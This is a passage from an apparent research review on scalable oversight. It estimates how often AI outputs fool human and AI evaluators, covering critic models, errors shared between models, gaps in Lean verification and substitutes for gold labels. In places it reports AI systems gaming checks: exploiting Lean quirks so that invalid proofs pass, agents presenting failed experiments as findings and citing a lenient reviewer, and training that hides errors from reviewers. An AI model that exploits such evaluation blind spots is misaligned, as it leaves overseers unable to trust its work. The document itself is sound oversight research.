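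When the assistant judged a sentence correctly, raters without help were right 71.3% of the time. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, and those who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than those without help, while raters who saw only the evidence did about as well as those without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Showing raters two opposing AI arguments brought no improvement, much as in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

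The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the assistant's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A forecaster can't subtract a fixed benefit from the unaided fooling rate, because the benefit depends on how good the evaluator already is.

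### Mistakes that critic and policy share

Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in a fraction *c* of the policy's wrong outputs. Evaluators still accept a fraction *x* of the outputs whose flaw it has found, and a fraction *y* of those whose flaw it has missed. The fooling rate is then

*f* = *cx* + (1−*c*)*y*.

If evaluators take a critic's silence as reassurance, *y* will be higher than their unaided fooling rate. The next table uses made-up numbers, with *x* at 0.2, *y* at 0.7 and an unaided rate of 0.5.

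| Share of the policy's flaws that the critic finds | Fooling rate with the critic |
|---|---|
| 90% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 55% |

In this example, the critic does harm if it finds fewer than 40% of the flaws. That threshold applies to this policy's errors, and the critic's detection rate on other errors can be misleading if the critic and the policy fail on the same cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much such overlap matters. They had pairs of models judge the same claims independently. If the two models accept fractions *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the false claims, they both accept

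*f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1−*f*₁)*f*₂(1−*f*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For rates of 10% and 5%, both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if the better model makes no mistake that the other doesn't share. The same two accuracies thus allow a tenfold difference in shared mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues found that 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, made many of the same errors. On three of the five datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. Disagreement between two models' verdicts from these classifiers exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

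Choosing a critic from a different model family helped little. With one type of classifier, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. In the example with rates of 10% and 5%, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share that both accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more strongly when one model judges text that another has written, as a critic does.

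The overlap also seems to grow with ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 130 models. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. They therefore used

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

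where the expected figure is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce. Among models from different developers, κ rose with accuracy, which means that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

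Rising correlation between models' errors weakens the objection that critics will keep pace with policies. Suppose two of today's models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. They both accept the same 7.2% of false claims, so the second model misses 36% of the first one's errors. Now suppose their successors each accept only 10%, but their errors have a correlation of 0.6. They both accept the same 6.4%, so the second misses 64% of the first one's errors. The error rates have halved, but each model is much worse at catching the other's remaining errors. These correlations are invented, and nobody has measured how fast the correlation between the errors of policies and their critics is rising.

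Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors also weakened the panel of judges in Zhou's experiment. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that reduces disputes between models to simpler points that a weak judge can check. The method also depends on disagreement, so it can't expose a false claim that both models accept.

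A model used as its own critic is less reliable on errors it can't fix without help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and asked Gemini 3 Flash to repair them. They then had the same model choose between a repaired answer and one that still contained the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help, but 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only after someone told it about the error.

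A second model can catch some of what the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The records of some reviews were also incomplete.

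The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment helped even though it shared all its parameters with the policy. Many of the policy's errors were probably slips that the same model could catch on a second look. It would be less likely to catch errors that it makes every time. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Convincing the judge was therefore harder in this experiment than finding the right verdict, so shared mistakes may not explain the part of the gap that the critic failed to close.

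### Measuring the rate for aided evaluators

AI help should push a projection below the unaided rate where the critic is better than the evaluator at spotting the policy's errors, and above it where evaluators trust a critic that shares those errors. To estimate the size of the adjustment, researchers would need to test the policy, critic and evaluator together on tasks with gold labels, and measure:

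- how often the critic finds the real flaw in the policy's own wrong outputs (*c*)
- how often evaluators accept a wrong output after the critic has found its flaw (*x*) and after it has missed it (*y*)
- how often evaluators accept right outputs (*t*), including those that draw a false objection
- how all of these change as the policy and critic become more capable and train against the evaluator.

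Researchers can study evaluators' trust in AI help by planting errors in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had altered to be wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with a wrong rating, they often left their own rating unchanged, so researchers should record the evaluator's final verdict as well as whether the evaluator noticed the error.

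Planted errors can't replace the first measurement, because they may be easier to notice than errors that both the critic and the policy miss. Elasky and colleagues recommend relying on a critic only after checking that it classifies the policy's answers better than the evaluator does. That check covers one policy at one time, but a projection also needs the trend. Researchers could begin to estimate the trend by repeating the check on successive generations of models, with the same evaluators and tasks hard enough that each new policy still makes mistakes.

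## Estimating the rate where nobody knows the right answer

Researchers can measure how well a critic or an evaluator spots errors only on tasks with gold labels, so every fooling rate described so far comes from such tasks. These tasks aren't a random sample of the work people will give to superhuman AI. They have gold labels because something made the right answer easy to establish, such as a short final answer, a set of tests or an expert with time to spare. The same features probably make wrong answers easier to catch.

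### The selection problem

A fooling rate measured on labelled tasks may therefore be too low for unlabelled ones. It can even be too low for the labelled tasks, because the people who set gold labels also miss errors. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong, but the labellers notice only 80 and mark the other 20 as right. A rater with less time catches 48 of the 80 and none of the 20. The measured fooling rate is 32 out of 80, or 40%, while the true rate is 52 out of 100, or 52%.

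Selection can also make the measured error rate too high, because researchers often pick tricky questions on purpose. Wen and colleagues, for example, paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Raters might be fooled less often on ordinary work of the same difficulty.

To carry a measured rate over to unlabelled tasks, researchers have to assume that the same evaluators accept the same policy's wrong outputs equally often whether or not a gold label exists:

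P(accept | wrong, label exists) = P(accept | wrong, no label exists).

Nobody can test this directly, because finding the right-hand side requires knowing which unlabelled outputs are wrong. Researchers can observe how often evaluators accept unlabelled outputs, but very different fooling rates can produce the same acceptance rate. If evaluators accept 70% of outputs, the policy might be right 70% of the time and the evaluators perfect, or the policy might always be wrong and fool them 70% of the time.

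Comparing easier and harder tasks that both have labels gives some indirect evidence. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly weak models, which did not have access to the known solutions, as judges of solutions to competition and research-level mathematics problems. It compared voting with OSVerify, the method it proposes. In voting, the judge assesses a solution many times and rejects it if enough of the verdicts are negative. In OSVerify, a model first lists possible errors and then checks each one separately. The table gives fooling rates when each judge may reject no more than 5% of right solutions.

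| Judge and method | Competition problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 62% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 42% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 17% | 40% |

The rate is higher on research-level problems in every row, and the difference is largest for the judge that did best on competition problems. Extra training cut the rate at which that judge was fooled from 30% to 10% on competition problems, but only from 42% to 38% on research-level ones. Using the 10% figure to predict the research-level rate would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly four. Both sets of problems have known solutions, though, so the comparison suggests that the rate would be higher on problems without known solutions, but not how much higher.

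How much the missing labels matter depends on why they are missing. Some problems are too hard for people to solve, but a computer can check a proposed solution. For other tasks, people could check any single output given enough time. For still others, nobody can reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, however long they spend.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal verification, a person or an AI system writes a claim and its proof in a precise language, and software such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms. Persuasive writing doesn't affect this check, and neither does a wide capability gap between the AI and its evaluators, so the software can label a proof valid or invalid even if no mathematician could have found it.

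On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof.

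One of those results shows how much work formal verification can save. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library. A mathematician who trusts Lean needs to read only those nine lines to know what the model proved.

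Lean establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to read that statement and check that it matches the original claim. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the original problems. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes two gaps, one between the author's claim and the version that the software checks, and one between that version and the verdict. Lean closes only the second. Leaving aside faults in Lean itself, a false claim can pass only if its formal version differs from it or relies on an unjustified extra axiom. For formally verified results, the fooling rate is therefore the fraction of false claims for which this happens and nobody notices.

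*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of how a mismatch can arise. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which some equation has no solution, but the equation has a solution for every *n*, so the number doesn't exist. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function will treat the number as 0, and Lean will accept proofs about it. Simple slips can also cause a mismatch. If an AI system is asked to formalise the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers but writes "prime" instead of "odd", Lean will accept a correct proof even though it proves a different theorem from the one intended.

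Such slips may be rare among all translations but common among accepted ones, because an altered problem can be much easier than the original. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 open problems and solves 9% of those it translates faithfully, which is close to the success rate of OpenAI's model on the problems it attempted. Suppose also that 2% of the translations, a made-up figure, accidentally make the problem easy to prove. Lean would then accept about 88 proofs of the intended claims and 20 proofs of something else, so about 18% of accepted proofs would not prove the intended claim. AI systems that keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it make this worse, since they can succeed by changing the problem.

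#### A true theorem with a faulty written proof

Even when a formal statement is faithful, a valid Lean proof of it does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true inequality about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for a Lean version of that proof. The model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. The Lean check confirmed the inequality but did not reveal the error in the original proof.

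They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Another bound differs in both form and proof. These differences are in intermediate steps and don't undermine the main theorem that Lean checked, but they matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas.

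Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to review 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. This suggests that faulty written proofs are common, although a mistake in a written proof does not necessarily invalidate its result.

#### Who checks the translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, even if it is given a solution to the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is faithful on every possible text, but it doesn't make a nine-line statement with standard definitions hard for a mathematician to check.

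Large bodies of translated work are a more practical problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a Lean user who checked them reported that he couldn't find any without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful, so those models must have accepted many wrong ones. Eigner and colleagues warn that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a translation is faithful, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way. They suggest changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the check. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, the formal version probably doesn't capture the claim.

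An AI can also fool a Lean user through the proof file rather than the translation. On the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute (2025) described AI systems exploiting quirks of the language to make a proof look believable when it isn't, for example by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem. He considered this "rare so far". Training a model to produce proofs that Lean accepts could make it more common, since such training rewards any method that gets a proof accepted.

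Formal verification helps less outside mathematics. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, had AI agents use Lean proofs to answer four scientific questions, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. In a typical proof of 300 lines, a person had to read only the assumptions and conclusions, which took up about 30 lines. But in those lines the person had to judge everything that Lean could not check, including whether the assumed law of heat loss applied to the cup. For a superhuman scientific theory, judging the assumptions could be the hardest part of the evaluation.

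### Outputs that people could check with more time

Many outputs have no gold label only because checking them would take too much human time. A forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this will be the more central case for overseeing AI. In its scenario, AI systems take a great many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them but don't have time to examine them all. The developer has to decide how much human effort to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch. According to the post, much of the risk from AI may come from early systems that are not much smarter than people, and it is implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a system if the project's whole budget went into examining it.

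On these tasks, researchers can avoid the selection problem by choosing outputs at random and having experts check each one thoroughly. Which outputs get labeled then depends on chance, not on how easy they are to check. Suppose evaluators accept 8,000 of 10,000 outputs. Experts check 100 of the accepted outputs and find 6 wrong, then check 100 of the rejected outputs and find 70 wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
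|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated wrong outputs | 480 | 1,400 | 1,880 |
| Estimated right outputs | 7,520 | 600 | 8,120 |

The estimated fooling rate is 480 out of 1,880, or about 26%, and *t* is about 93%. Both estimates come from 200 thorough checks instead of 10,000. The experts have to examine rejected outputs too, because checking only the accepted ones would show only what share of those are wrong.

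Random checks work less well for rare errors. If experts examine 300 accepted outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted outputs is below about 1%. They would have to examine about 30,000 outputs without finding an error to lower that limit to one in 10,000. A developer worried about a single catastrophic action may therefore be unable to run enough checks, even if each one is perfectly reliable.

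The forum post suggests that developers might train powerful models on far fewer but more expensive human judgements. Those judgements would be much more thorough than the ones raters made in three or ten minutes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the rates from that experiment would be too high. The post also calls for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it. The studies of human raters didn't measure this, because none of them varied the time allowed for the same outputs.

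Time can also limit checking. A two-month review may be affordable, but it will come too late to stop an action or correct a model during training. The resulting label could still be used to estimate a fooling rate for that model, though developers may have replaced the model by then.

### Research judgements without clear criteria

More time doesn't help if people would reach the wrong verdict anyway. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though it is hard to define what makes a picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. In safety research, one such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model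 is scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

If reviewers made random mistakes, researchers could average many verdicts and use the result as a gold label for estimating the fooling rate. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic mistake that most reviewers share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and a larger panel of them would have endorsed the idea more firmly. Experiments and a new theory eventually overturned it.

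Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates a policy's errors among those reviewers miss, because the policy loses reward only for errors they notice. Suppose 40 of 100 research reports contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 30 of these and miss 10. Suppose training then eliminates 27 of the 30 kinds of error reviewers catch and none of the 10 they miss.

| | Reports with an error | Errors caught | Errors missed | Fooling rate |
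|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| After training | 13 | 3 | 10 | 77% |

The reports have improved, since only 13 now contain an error. But the reviewers find only 3 of those errors, so they see the number fall by 90%, from 30 to 3. They would see the same fall if the 10 hidden errors had never existed, so they can't tell from their own records whether any errors are hidden. On tasks with gold labels, a researcher could find the 10 errors and correct the estimate.

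Even if we knew how often individual reports fool people, we couldn't infer from that alone how often people are fooled by a conclusion that draws on many reports. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't scheming but share an assumption about how such systems work. If each paper independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were would be about one in ten million. But if the shared assumption had a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers would mislead whenever it was, the chance would be at least 5%. Reviewers could assess every paper correctly on its own terms and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

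One proposed remedy is to break a hard judgement into smaller questions that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but some parts will also lack a clear answer. Methods such as debate also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

Their paper is an argument about future systems and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such errors. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

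#### Asking people who have already done the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge open-ended work. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

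The authors rejected both AI papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without human help, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

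Neither paper fooled its reviewer, but we can't estimate a useful fooling rate from two papers with obvious faults. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The design's main advantage is that the reviewers already had their own answer, which brought them closer to having a gold label than ordinary reviewers are. That advantage disappears when no person has answered the question.

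The agents in the study could consult a separate copy of the model and three external reviewing tools. The copy rejected every draft it saw, and its criticisms overlapped a good deal with those of the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the copy may have judged the drafts on their merits or may simply reject every paper. They couldn't measure *t* because the sample contained no good papers. One of the external tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports. An agent that can choose which reviewer to cite applies mild optimisation pressure.

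Ordinary peer review is a poor substitute for a gold label. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would have disagreed on about 38% of the papers, so the real committees did only somewhat better than chance.

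### Substitutes for gold labels

Without known correct answers, researchers can still try to estimate indirectly how often an AI fools its evaluators. The available methods are planting errors, looking for contradictions, waiting for outcomes and comparing independent reviewers.

#### Planted errors

Researchers can insert errors into correct work and count how many the evaluators miss, as in the studies of AI assistance. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

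The result applies to the policy's own errors only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. They could be harder to find because the policy was trained for approval, or because people can plant only the errors they think of. They could be easier to find if a capable agent tries to hide the planted errors and the policy's own are unintentional. Researchers can compare the two kinds on tasks with gold labels, but applying that comparison to other tasks requires the same untestable assumption as before.

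#### Contradictions

If an AI system gives incompatible answers to related questions, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such rules to detect errors in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found contradictions in AI systems' chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgements, including a chess engine's opposing assessments of equivalent positions. A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), found that more consistent forecasters tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known.

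Contradictions can also provide a minimum for how often evaluators are fooled. If an evaluator accepts two incompatible answers, the policy has fooled them at least once. Suppose evaluators judge 200 pairs of answers, 30 of which are contradictory, and accept both answers in 18 of those 30. They have accepted at least 18 wrong answers. This count leaves out every error the policy makes consistently, and a policy that learns to avoid contradictions could reduce the count without becoming more accurate.

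#### Outcomes

People find some errors over time. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within 24 hours because of errors. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October. These 17 cases are a minimum for the number of faulty proofs, because the errors found in the first few days are likely to be the easiest to find.

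Researchers could also use the release to study the selection problem. Eigner and colleagues quote a warning in OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. Mathematicians could record their verdicts on the unformalised results now and compare them with later formal proofs or refutations. If they accepted wrong results more often among the newly settled results than among those that already had a label, the labelled tasks were too easy. But results that nobody formalises or refutes would still have no label, and errors may be hardest to find in those.

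Evaluators cannot wait for the outcome when that outcome is the harm the evaluation was meant to prevent, such as the release of a dangerous system.

#### Overlap between reviewers

When two people review the same work independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in a second.

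Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 errors in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the 15 they found imply a total of 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two reviewers together found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so an estimated 5 remain. If each error belongs to a separate output, their estimated combined fooling rate is 5 out of 30, or about 17%.

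The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than any other error. In practice, some errors are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer would find about 20 errors, and they would have about 13 in common. The estimated total would again be about 30, although there are 60 errors. This happens even if neither reviewer influences the other. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers have different specialities and so find few of the same errors.

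The estimate does not count errors that neither reviewer can see. The table shows the effect of adding 40 such errors to the original example.

| Evaluator | Errors found | Estimated fooling rate (30 errors) | True fooling rate (70 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who found 20 | 20 | 33% | 71% |
| Reviewer who found 15 | 15 | 50% | 79% |
| Both together | 25 | 17% | 64% |

Both reviewers would report the same findings whether or not those 40 errors existed. AI reviewers may be especially prone to this problem, since different models tend to make the same mistakes. A third reviewer, human or AI, would improve the estimate only if that reviewer could find some of the 40.
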